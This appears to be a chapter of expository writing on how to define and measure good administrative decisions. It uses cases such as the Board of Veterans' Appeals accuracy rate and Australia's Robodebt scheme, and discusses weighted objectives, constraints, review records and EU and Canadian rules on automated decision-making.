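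The chapter also discusses software that chose patients for extra medical care by predicting how much each would cost. Black patients cost less than equally ill patients of other races, because of differences in who sought and received care, so the software underestimated how much they would benefit. The health system may simply have wanted to cut costs, in which case the target matched its goal and the goal was at fault. Better data can't fix that, though it can fix a target that doesn't match the goal, which is how people usually describe this case.

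An agency can miss an entire type of error because of which decisions it checks. Suppose it makes 50 wrongful refusals and 50 wrongful grants in 1,000 decisions, and 20 of the wrongly refused people appeal and win. If the agency counts only successful appeals as errors, it will find 20 errors instead of 100. All 20 will be refusals, because people who are granted money don't appeal, so an official could achieve a perfect record by this measure by granting every claim.

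An agency can also choose to look for only one kind of error. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a US federal advisory body, describes a review programme that the Social Security Administration ran in the early 1980s. The programme initially selected judges who were especially likely to grant disability benefits. Reviewers who mostly read generous judges' decisions will find wrongful grants but few wrongful refusals, and judges who want to avoid review have a reason to refuse more people. In 1984 a federal court criticised the agency's "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates". Lawsuits and political opposition eventually ended the programme.

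### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, where a measure of the money supply may stop tracking the economy after a central bank starts trying to control that measure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

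A benefits agency could run into the same problem. Suppose it wants its officials to read files carefully, and notices that careful officials tend to mention every medical report in their decision letters. Out of 1,000 letters, 700 follow a careful reading, and 630 of those mention every report. The other 300 follow a hasty reading, and 30 of those mention every report. So about 95% of the letters that mention every report (630 out of 660) follow a careful reading, which makes mentioning every report a good proxy for careful reading.

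The agency then starts to reward officials for these letters, and someone writes a template that lists every report automatically. The measured rate rises from 66% to 100%, but officials still read the file carefully in only 700 of the 1,000 cases. A passing letter is therefore no longer evidence that the official who sent it read the file carefully.

The earnings record is different, because it was a bad proxy for disability before anyone used it. An agency can discover a bad proxy by comparing it with careful assessments of a sample of old cases. The letters would have passed that check, because officials wrote the old ones when they had no reason to write them for the sake of the score. To discover a failure like that of the letters, an agency has to keep checking after it sets the target.

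### The accuracy rate at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

When the US Department of Veterans Affairs refuses a disability claim, the veteran can appeal to the department's Board of Veterans' Appeals, and then to an independent court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme, in which staff attorneys checked a random sample of draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the veteran received it. The Board wanted the programme to measure its accuracy and reduce the number of decisions the court sent back.

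The Board counted a decision as accurate only if reviewers found no deficiency in any of six areas. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), an audit by the US Congress's investigators, lists these as the issues, the evidence, the law, the reasons, the procedure and the format, which included spelling and grammar. By this measure, 87% of decisions were accurate in 2001. The auditors thought the Board was understating its accuracy, because format accounted for 38% of the deficiencies and the court wouldn't normally send a decision back for that. Without the format errors, the rate was 92%.

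The same audit reported that the court had reversed or sent back the Board's decision, at least in part, in about 67% of the appeals it didn't dismiss on procedural grounds. This is compatible with a rate of 87% or 92% because the court decided only about 1,800 such appeals a year. It therefore reversed or sent back about 1,200 decisions a year, roughly 3% of all Board decisions. Veterans tend to appeal decisions they think they can overturn, so the court's figure can't simply be applied to the rest.

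*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) reports a better test. The Board chose drafts for review at random, so the researchers could fairly compare reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones. If the reviewers were catching errors, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, or the court should have sent fewer of them back. Using data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, the researchers found that review had no appreciable effect on either.

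Two of them, Daniel Ho and David Marcus, give further results in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. The Board reported accuracy rates of 91% to 95%. But when veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of errors, the court sent back three-quarters of them. The reviewers also found defective reasons only one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. Veterans' choices about what to appeal can't explain that gap, because both were looking at the same decisions.

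Such lenient reviewing also limited how much good the programme could do. The reported accuracy of 94% meant that reviewers found fault with about six drafts in a hundred. Even if judges had corrected all six, most of the decisions that the court later sent back would have gone out unchanged.

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because correcting errors conflicted with meeting the accuracy target. Each error a reviewer recorded gave a judge the chance to fix a decision, but also lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) adds that such performance measures affect an agency's funding.

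A later audit, GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), reports that reviewers checked 1,779 drafts under the Board's newer appeals system in 2022 and found errors in 144, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. The Board would have met its goal of 92% if the reviewers had recorded errors in two fewer drafts. The auditors found that one official calculated the rate with nobody checking the work, and that the Board had lost the original data for two of the four years they examined. They don't accuse anyone of adjusting the figures.

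The accuracy rate didn't seem to change with the pressure on judges either. The Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, an increase of 62%, and still reported 94% accuracy for 2018. A typical case has thousands of pages of exhibits, and each judge had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." The judges may have worked much faster without making more mistakes, but we can't tell from the accuracy rate, because it misses most of the errors a court would find.

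The Board has a partial defence. Its officials told GAO that reviewers look only for "undebatable" errors, out of respect for the judges' discretion. About three-quarters of the court's reasons for sending decisions back concerned inadequate explanations, which the officials considered a subjective ground. The court rarely reversed the Board outright, and many cases went back by agreement between the lawyers, without a judge examining them. But in such agreements the department generally acknowledges a mistake or the need for more information, and the veteran has to wait for another decision either way.

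The Board's "accuracy" figure was closer to the lawyer's definition of a good decision than to the computer scientist's, though it left out most failures to give adequate reasons. The reviewers didn't decide the claims afresh, so the figure didn't measure the share of veterans who got the right answer. It didn't measure consistency either. When GAO recommended that the Board study whether its judges decide consistently, the Board refused, saying that it would be inappropriate to force consistency on independent judges. This is a weak reason, because the Board could study the differences between judges without removing them.

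Several people noticed the problem. The department's general counsel questioned the accuracy rate in 2010 because the court was sending back so many decisions. In 2017 about 100 staff attorneys told congressional committees that they had lost confidence in the Board's management. David Ames, who had run the quality review office, came to suspect that its work wasn't helping veterans and later co-wrote the study. Congress could have compared the Board's figures with the court's. Its own auditors had both sets of figures in 2002 and still concluded that the Board was more accurate than it claimed.

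According to GAO, the Board has since involved more than one official in calculating the rate, and it now requires judges to say in writing whether they accept a reviewer's correction. GAO's last dated update, from October 2024, still lists all four of its recommendations as open. *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, an article by the law firm CCK Law, reports that the court still returns about 80% of the Board decisions it reviews.

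### Robodebt

The Board's review could have worked if its reviewers had applied the court's standard, but Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a proxy that was bad from the start. Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, which recipients have to report, whereas the tax office's figures covered the whole year. *‘Crude and cruel’*, from The Daily Aus, explains that the scheme compared the two and, if they suggested an overpayment, issued a debt notice without human oversight.

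To compare them, the scheme spread the yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. The tax office's total of A$13,000, divided by 26, is A$500 a fortnight. The person appears to have earned that much in each fortnight on the benefit, and so to have hidden 13 × A$500, or A$6,500. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned (a simplified rule), the scheme would demand A$3,250 from someone who owed nothing.

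Averaging can also miss people who hid income. The next table compares the person described above with someone who worked only while on the benefit and reported half their earnings.

| | Honest claimant | Claimant who hid income |
|---|---|---|
| Earned per fortnight while on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reported per fortnight while on benefit | A$0 | A$500 |
| Earned per fortnight in the rest of the year | A$1,000 | A$0 |
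| Average per fortnight over the year | A$500 | A$500 |
| Income that averaging suggests was hidden | A$6,500 | A$0 |
| Income actually hidden | A$0 | A$6,500 |

Averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings are steady all year. People on unemployment benefits often have irregular earnings, because many of them have just lost a job or are about to start one, so the scheme's use of averaging was especially unsuitable for them.

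Jones reports in *Fearful and forceless* that the scheme unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, or about A$4,000 each. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019, in a case the government conceded, and the two sides reached a settlement worth A$1.2 billion in 2020. The prime minister apologised the same year.

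A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), then examined how the scheme had started and why it had lasted so long. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), a financial regulator's summary, reports the inquiry's finding that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income calculation provisions of the Social Security Act. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the inquiry's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

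Some of the people who received notices may have been overpaid. But a debt depended on what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and an average couldn't establish that. People had to find old payslips to prove that they owed nothing.

Robodebt was cheap and applied one formula to everybody, which are virtues under Mashaw's model of bureaucratic rationality. But that model also requires accuracy, and the scheme failed that requirement, along with the lawyer's test of authority and the psychologist's test of correspondence. It did serve the aim of saving money. Under that aim, an error that harmed a claimant counted as a success, because a payment on a false debt improved the budget as much as a payment on a real one. The government therefore had little reason to look for mistakes.

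Before sending any notices, the department could have discovered the problem by comparing a few hundred people's averaged incomes with their payslips. The inquiry also heard evidence that public servants had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that an appeals tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme was running. But each decision bound the department only in that case, so it could lose one and keep using income averaging for everyone else. The inquiry's report also examined the roles of government lawyers, the ombudsman and the information commissioner, none of whom stopped the scheme.

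Efforts to hold individuals responsible have been slow. The inquiry referred six public officials to Australia's new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* quotes the commission as saying that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and that another investigation would add no value. The commission later reversed that decision, heard 39 witnesses in private and published a 445-page report. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece, criticises the secrecy and the report's ready acceptance of the witnesses' accounts. The government did agree in 2025 to pay the victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

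A similar problem may already exist in care for older Australians. In November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, warned that the government risked repeating Robodebt. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report on the warning, describes a tool that determines how much help older people get at home. It often underestimates what they need, and the assessors who meet them aren't allowed to correct its result. The government finished consulting the public on rules for automated decisions in January 2025 but hasn't said when it will publish a draft. Parliament is still considering a bill, introduced by Kate Chaney MP in September 2026, that would require agencies to tell people when a system has made a decision about them, explain it and let them ask for a review.

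### The case for measuring

In their 2021 report, Ho and colleagues argue against responding to these failures by measuring less and trusting officials and the appeal system more. Their reason is that when a system decides hundreds of thousands of cases, most errors stay hidden unless someone looks for them. Appeals reveal only some errors, and they rarely reveal wrongful grants, because people who win don't appeal. Many people with good cases can't afford a lawyer or don't know how to appeal, and whether an immigrant appeals may depend on whether the government is detaining them. The report also cites the study of the Board, which found that errors were about as common in decisions nobody appealed as in decisions overall.

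Appeals don't necessarily teach an agency much either. By the early 2000s, the Social Security Administration knew that higher bodies kept sending back its judges' decisions for largely the same reasons, and that this had little effect on how the judges decided. It later studied errors across many cases and found that some came from unclear policies. After it clarified the policies, its judges decided such cases more accurately and consistently. Appeals could easily have left the problem undetected, because each one corrects a single decision.

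In *The New Due Process*, a forthcoming law review article, Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer (2027) base a legal argument on the same point. Many people go to court without a lawyer and can't make much use of their procedural rights. Engstrom and colleagues therefore think that due process should also cover how courts manage accuracy across all their cases. This is close to Mashaw's idea of what an agency owes claimants. On this view, an agency that never checks its error rate may be treating people unfairly even if it offers each person a hearing.

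Ho, Marcus and Ray defend measurement, but they warn that pressure to report good results can lead reviewers to relax their standard without formally changing it, and that no single measure captures quality. They also see a dilemma in choosing reviewers, because insiders know the work but have a conflict of interest, while outsiders are more independent but may know less. They suggest comparing any measure with other evidence. If courts send back decisions that passed review as often as decisions nobody reviewed, the agency should reconsider its standard.

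Researchers could expose the Board's accuracy rate this way only because the Board had chosen drafts at random for many years and recorded what happened to them. If the Board had relied on its judges' good sense and kept no figures, the judges might have made just as many mistakes, and nobody could have shown that the review wasn't reducing them.

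## Can the definitions be combined in one objective?

The Board of Veterans' Appeals judged its work by a single figure, which left out most of what veterans or a court cared about. An agency might try to do better by combining accuracy, lawful procedure and sound judgment. It could add all three up in one score, look for the most accurate system among the lawful ones, or use a machine only to estimate facts and leave the rest to people.

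### Putting a price on a hearing

Suppose an agency must decide 1,000 benefit claims on a fixed budget and can choose between two designs. Under design A, it spends the money on medical reports and a better model, makes 40 errors and gives nobody a hearing. Under design B, it spends the money on hearings for all 1,000 claimants and makes 60 errors.

A weighted sum needs a common unit. If each error counts as 1 and each missed hearing as h, the total loss is 40 + 1,000h for design A and 60 for design B. Design B is better when

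40 + 1,000h > 60

and so when h is more than 20/1,000, or one fiftieth of an error. If the agency counts a missed hearing as a hundredth of an error, it should choose design A (a loss of 50 against 60). If it counts one as three hundredths, it should choose design B (60 against 70).

The 60 errors already reflect any effect that hearings have on accuracy, so h has to measure whatever else a hearing is worth. Some economists would set it at zero. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe Richard Posner's view that legal procedure should minimise the cost of errors plus the direct cost of running the procedure. On this view, a hearing is an expense that may prevent errors, so design A is the better choice. Anyone who thinks people deserve a hearing even when it prevents no errors would have to add a third term for that.

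A survey could suggest a value for h. In the hiring experiment by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, job seekers valued a human's final say about as much as a 20-percentage-point cut in wrongful rejections, which makes a human decision worth about a fifth of an error per qualified applicant. That is ten times the value design B needs. But a human decision isn't the same as a hearing, and the job seekers were choosing between hypothetical systems. Surveys also measure what people want, which may differ from what an agency owes them.

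A weighted sum can include many of these definitions. Its error terms cover expected loss from computer science and correspondence from psychology. The agency could add a penalty for deciding identical files differently. The sum is also coherent in that it applies the same trade-offs to every claim. It could include claimants' ratings, but that might reward the agency for writing soothing letters.

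A single objective can't include a right, because a right shouldn't disappear when the numbers change. Suppose the agency sets h = 0.03 and chooses design B. A year later, a supplier offers a model that would cut design A's errors from 40 to 25. Design A's loss is now 25 + 30 = 55, which is less than design B's 60, so the agency switches to design A and 1,000 claimants a year lose their hearings, even though neither the law nor their circumstances have changed.

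The sum also doesn't depend on who suffers the errors. Metikoš and van Domselaar contrast Posner with Ronald Dworkin, who thought that a wrong decision does its victim a moral harm, which gains to other people can't cancel out. Dworkin still thought a democracy could limit its spending on accuracy and decide how much risk of this harm to accept, provided that everyone bears the risk equally. Design A has 40 errors whether they fall on claimants at random or all on people with back pain, and Dworkin would object strongly to the second pattern.

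### Minimising errors among lawful decisions

The agency could instead make lawfulness a constraint. It would reject every unlawful design, then choose the remaining design with the lowest expected loss. If the law requires a hearing before any refusal, the agency would reject design A, however few errors it makes.

The designers can still try to improve on design B. People whose claims the agency grants in full don't usually need a hearing, so under design C the agency might grant 500 clear claims from the written file and hear the other 500 claimants. If it spent the savings on medical reports and made only 50 errors, design C would be better than design B, and no one would lose a claim without a hearing.

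*The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) proposes a general version of this approach for AI systems whose decisions take effect directly. For each type of decision, the developer lists conditions that either hold or fail. The system may act only if all of them hold. Otherwise it must wait, pass the case to a person or ask for more information. No benefit from acting can outweigh a failed condition.

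Lavi's example is an online platform whose AI proposes to disable a user's account. Automated checks have flagged the account repeatedly, it resembles known malicious accounts, its history is suspicious and the model's confidence is high. If the platform combined these signals in a weighted score, it would disable the account. But nobody has checked whether someone hijacked the user's device, or whether other people coordinated their complaints. Under Lavi's rule, the platform can't disable the account without that check.

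Lavi also offers a proof that weighted scores can't guarantee such conditions. Suppose a system scores a proposed refusal out of 10, with up to 5 points for the model's confidence, 3 for medical evidence and 2 for a hearing, and the refusal goes ahead if it scores at least 7. A refusal with full points for confidence and medical evidence scores 8 without a hearing. The proof relies on cases like this, where the other points are enough to pass. If the designers raised the pass mark to 9, no refusal could pass without a hearing.

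Lavi would answer that the score has then become a constraint under another name. That is correct, but it means that a constraint behaves like a very large penalty. A constraint also involves a tradeoff that nobody has to state. If designs A and B were the only options, an agency that insisted on hearings would accept 20 extra errors to provide them.

Constraints work well for the parts of the lawyer's definition that can be checked off a list: the right official decided, the claimant got notice and time to reply, the postcode was not an input, and the decision letter contains reasons. Constraints can also enforce some coherence, for example by requiring the same answer for identical files. Accuracy stays in the objective, as in the computer scientist's definition.

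This design can fail even when every condition is clear. Conditions may conflict, as Chouldechova showed for measures of fairness, and a law that required incompatible conditions would leave the agency no lawful option. Officials can also meet a condition in form only, like those who used a template to list every medical report.

Mistaken checks are another problem. Suppose a refusal or grant has to meet ten conditions, and each check wrongly fails 5% of lawful decisions. If these mistakes are independent, a lawful decision has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of passing all ten checks. The system would delay about 400 of every 1,000 lawful decisions.

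How much that matters depends on what happens in the meantime. Lavi treats inaction as a proper outcome, not an error. This suits the account suspension, because the user keeps the account while somebody investigates, but a disabled person whose claim is on hold gets no money. The agency could pay people while they wait, as George Eldridge wanted, but it would then have to decide how much to risk on claims that might fail.

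### Who decides what "reasonable" means?

Many legal conditions, such as acting reasonably and giving adequate reasons, require judgment to check. Lavi's suggested conditions include proportionality and sufficient evidence, but Lavi leaves their content to people who know each field. Deciding whether a refusal is proportionate means weighing the harm it does against the good it achieves, which is the weighing that the constraint was supposed to rule out.

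The designers could make the vague word precise, for example by defining "sufficient evidence" as two medical reports, which a computer can count. But then a claimant with one conclusive report from a specialist would have too little evidence, even though a claimant with two careless reports would have enough.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, suggested a reply in 2018 that draws on the economics of contracts. The parties to a contract can't foresee everything, and writing down everything they can foresee would take too long. They sign anyway because the law, the courts and shared customs supply the missing terms. If a caterer agrees to deliver lunch for fifty people, the caterer and the customer needn't write down that the food must be fit to eat.

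On this view, an AI system's objective is incomplete in the same way as a contract, and more careful drafting will never complete it. The specification can therefore use a word like "reasonable" and leave an outside institution to decide what it means. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can interpret its objective as people interpret an incomplete contract, with these institutions in mind.

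Current language models can probably do some of this. A model given the whole file would probably flag "no foot problems" as a strange entry for an amputee, which the caregiver software could not do. But predicting how a court would fill a gap doesn't give the model the court's authority to fill it. A new question may also have no ruling to learn from, and two models could give different, equally plausible answers.

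The comparison with contracts also holds only if disputes reach someone who can settle them. A business that loses money under a contract can sue, but many claimants who are refused never appeal. The Robodebt scheme continued for years although a tribunal kept rejecting its method in individual cases. Outside institutions can fill the gaps in an agency's objective only if they hear enough of the disputes and can find out what the system did. When the agency loses a case, it also has to change the system, not only the one decision.

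### Splitting the work

Under a division of labour, the model estimates facts, such as whether the claimant can stand for an hour, but doesn't interpret words like "reasonable". An official hears the claimant, decides whether the facts meet the legal test and writes the reasons. Computer scientists and psychologists can check the model's estimates for accuracy and calibration, while a court reviews the hearing and the reasons. English law can accommodate this arrangement. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) explains that the official whom the law names as decision maker may take advice but may not delegate the decision entirely.

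This design has no single objective, so the software does not set how many errors a hearing is worth. The agency still has to choose between spending on better estimates and on hearings, as it did with designs A and B. It makes that choice in its budget, where managers and legislators can at least see it.

Facts and judgments are also hard to separate. If the agency trains a model on old decisions to estimate whether people are disabled, the estimates will reflect the officials' views about what counts as disabled as well as the medical facts. The agency could avoid this by training the model to estimate something narrower, such as how long someone can stand, but it may not have reliable records of that.

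The arrangement can fail if officials accept nearly every estimate, because the model's estimates then effectively determine the decisions. It can also fail if officials depart from the estimates for bad reasons, as most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' bail study did. The rate of agreement doesn't show how carefully officials check the estimates. An official who accepts 98% of them may have checked each one carefully and found the model to be good, or may not have looked at any. The agency could test this by including practice files with estimates it knows are wrong and seeing whether officials notice.

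An official may also struggle to give reasons for a decision that depends on a tool's estimate that nobody can explain. Metikoš and van Domselaar show that whether the official can give adequate reasons depends on why one values giving people reasons. Some philosophers value it mainly because it lets people take part in the decision as rational adults. A judge can satisfy these philosophers by explaining why he or she relied on the tool, because human judges' real motives are hidden too, and people argue about the reasons that judges offer.

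To catch errors, claimants need an explanation that matches what the model did. Developers often explain a complex model by changing its inputs slightly and seeing how the output changes, but this can produce several plausible explanations that contradict one another. They could instead use a simpler model whose workings they can read directly. If it is less accurate, Posner's approach could favour the complex one, but the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that simple models can predict reoffending just as accurately as complex ones.

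For benefit claims, an accurate explanation seems worth some loss of accuracy in the model. The claimant may be the only person who knows that a medical report is out of date, but can't point this out without knowing that the estimate relied on it.

### Records for outside reviewers

Courts and auditors can correct a system only if they can find out how it works and what people did with it. Cobbe and colleagues propose that organisations make automated decisions "reviewable" by keeping suitable records throughout the process. They take the idea from judicial review in England, which also looks mainly at the process behind a decision.

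Earlier proposals often concentrated on explaining the model. Cobbe and colleagues argue that many problems start outside it, for example in the system's purpose or in how staff use it. Companies may deliberately hide information about these, but often nobody thinks to write it down. The framework divides the process into four stages. The next table lists the steps in each stage, with examples of records that the agency in the invented claim could keep.

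| Stage | Steps | Records for the invented claim |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, procurement | Why the agency wanted the system, which risks it expected, and the contract with the supplier |
| Model building | Collecting data, preparing it, training, testing | Where the old claims came from, why the agency chose its label, and how it defined and tested fairness |
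| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | How the agency trained its staff, what the official saw besides the 40%, what the official did, and what happened to the claimant |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What auditors found, what the agency changed, and what it told the claimant or a court |

Managers are mainly responsible for commissioning, and should record what the system will do and what it replaces. They also need a contract that lets them audit the supplier, or they may be unable to answer a court's questions later. During model building, developers make choices that look technical but affect what counts as a good decision, such as which proxy to use. They should record the alternatives they rejected, and they need the managers' approval for the important choices.

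In the decision-making stage, the agency has to record what happens, because daily practice often differs from the manual. If the manual requires officials to read the whole file but the log shows that they open only the score, a court should know. The investigation stage covers checks by both the agency and outsiders. Its records should include what the agency did about each problem, so a later reviewer can see whether the agency fixed the cause.

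Reviewers can often use these records without understanding the model's mathematics. To find out whether a postcode affected the refusal, they could check which inputs the developers selected, what data they trained the model on and what the official entered for this claimant. That would show whether the system used the postcode directly. Another input might still be a proxy for it, so the reviewers would also need to test the system with altered files.

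Keeping every possible record would be a mistake, because reviewers could miss the important ones and a detailed log of disability claims would contain a lot of private medical information. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records to be accurate, no more detailed than necessary, and both relevant and understandable to the people who will review them.

The framework doesn't define a good decision. A computer scientist could use the records to measure errors, a lawyer to check whether a hearing took place, and a psychologist to see how officials respond to the estimates. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that records achieve little unless someone has the power to act on them. Australian officials had advice that questioned Robodebt's legality, so better records alone would probably not have stopped the scheme.

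### Current law as a specification

A developer could look for a definition of a good decision in the rules that already apply to automated systems. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

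A benefits agency would normally rely on the exception for decisions that a law authorises. Article 22 doesn't list minimum safeguards for that exception, so claimants depend more on the safeguards in the authorising law. A disability claim also involves health data, which an agency may use for such a decision only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, follows the lawyer's definition because it protects people's chance to be heard and sets no standard of accuracy. A fully automated refusal can breach it even if the claimant was not entitled, but a careless refusal by an official can't. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July 2026 that a proposal to amend the GDPR and other laws still had to go through the legislative process, and disagreement had delayed a vote.

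*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned what people can find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had given her a bad score. The agency told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The Austrian court that referred the case said the information the agency gave her even suggested that she was creditworthy.

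The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her personal data it had used and how. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and the agency could not use the system's complexity as an excuse. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the ruling, adds that a company can't simply refuse to explain because of trade secrets, but must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

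This is also a lawyer's definition, because the explanation is meant to let people challenge the decision. The words "actually applied" also favour accurate explanations over merely plausible ones. Developers can test the kind of explanation the court suggested by changing the file and running the system again.

The ruling is binding throughout the EU, but the right it explains covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that most AI in courts assists judges instead of replacing them, so this right would usually not apply. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader. It covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems for assessing claims to public benefits and for helping judges research and apply the law. An affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation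 of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, most of the Act, including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The regulation also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply with the Act. A benefits agency that installs its system before December 2027 may therefore have almost three more years to comply, unless it significantly changes the design.

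Article 86 of the AI Act also follows the legal definition of a good decision, since it requires an explanation but not a correct answer. The Act does require high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, which fits the computer science definition, but that requirement has been postponed.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to combining the definitions. Its aims include accuracy, consistency and procedural fairness. It is a Treasury Board instruction to federal departments, not a statute, and it remains in force after the 2025 amendments. An earlier version required departments to complete an impact assessment and publish the results before using a system, to repeat the assessment if the system's functions changed, and to tell people in advance about automated decisions. The 2021 edition required departments to explain to the people affected how and why they made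 each decision.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a scored questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it. The score puts the system at one of four levels, each with its own conditions. Before the 2025 amendments, for example, a human had to make the final decision at the two highest levels.

Canada therefore uses a weighted score to choose the constraints. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, its risk score is cut by 15%. A system with a risk score of 55% would drop to about 47%, which moves it from the third level to the second, where the earlier rules let it decide without direct human involvement. Lavi's approach would forbid this, because it doesn't let good performance on other questions remove a condition. The score is still a sensible way to avoid imposing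 the same costly procedure on a parking permit and a disability benefit, provided that it reflects the harm a wrong decision would do.

These rules would greatly change how the agency handled the invented claim. Depending on the country, it might have to notify the claimant, let them respond, put a person in charge of the decision and explain the result. Even then, an official could still have a claim with a 40% chance of being valid, and would have to check the benefit statute to see whether that is enough.
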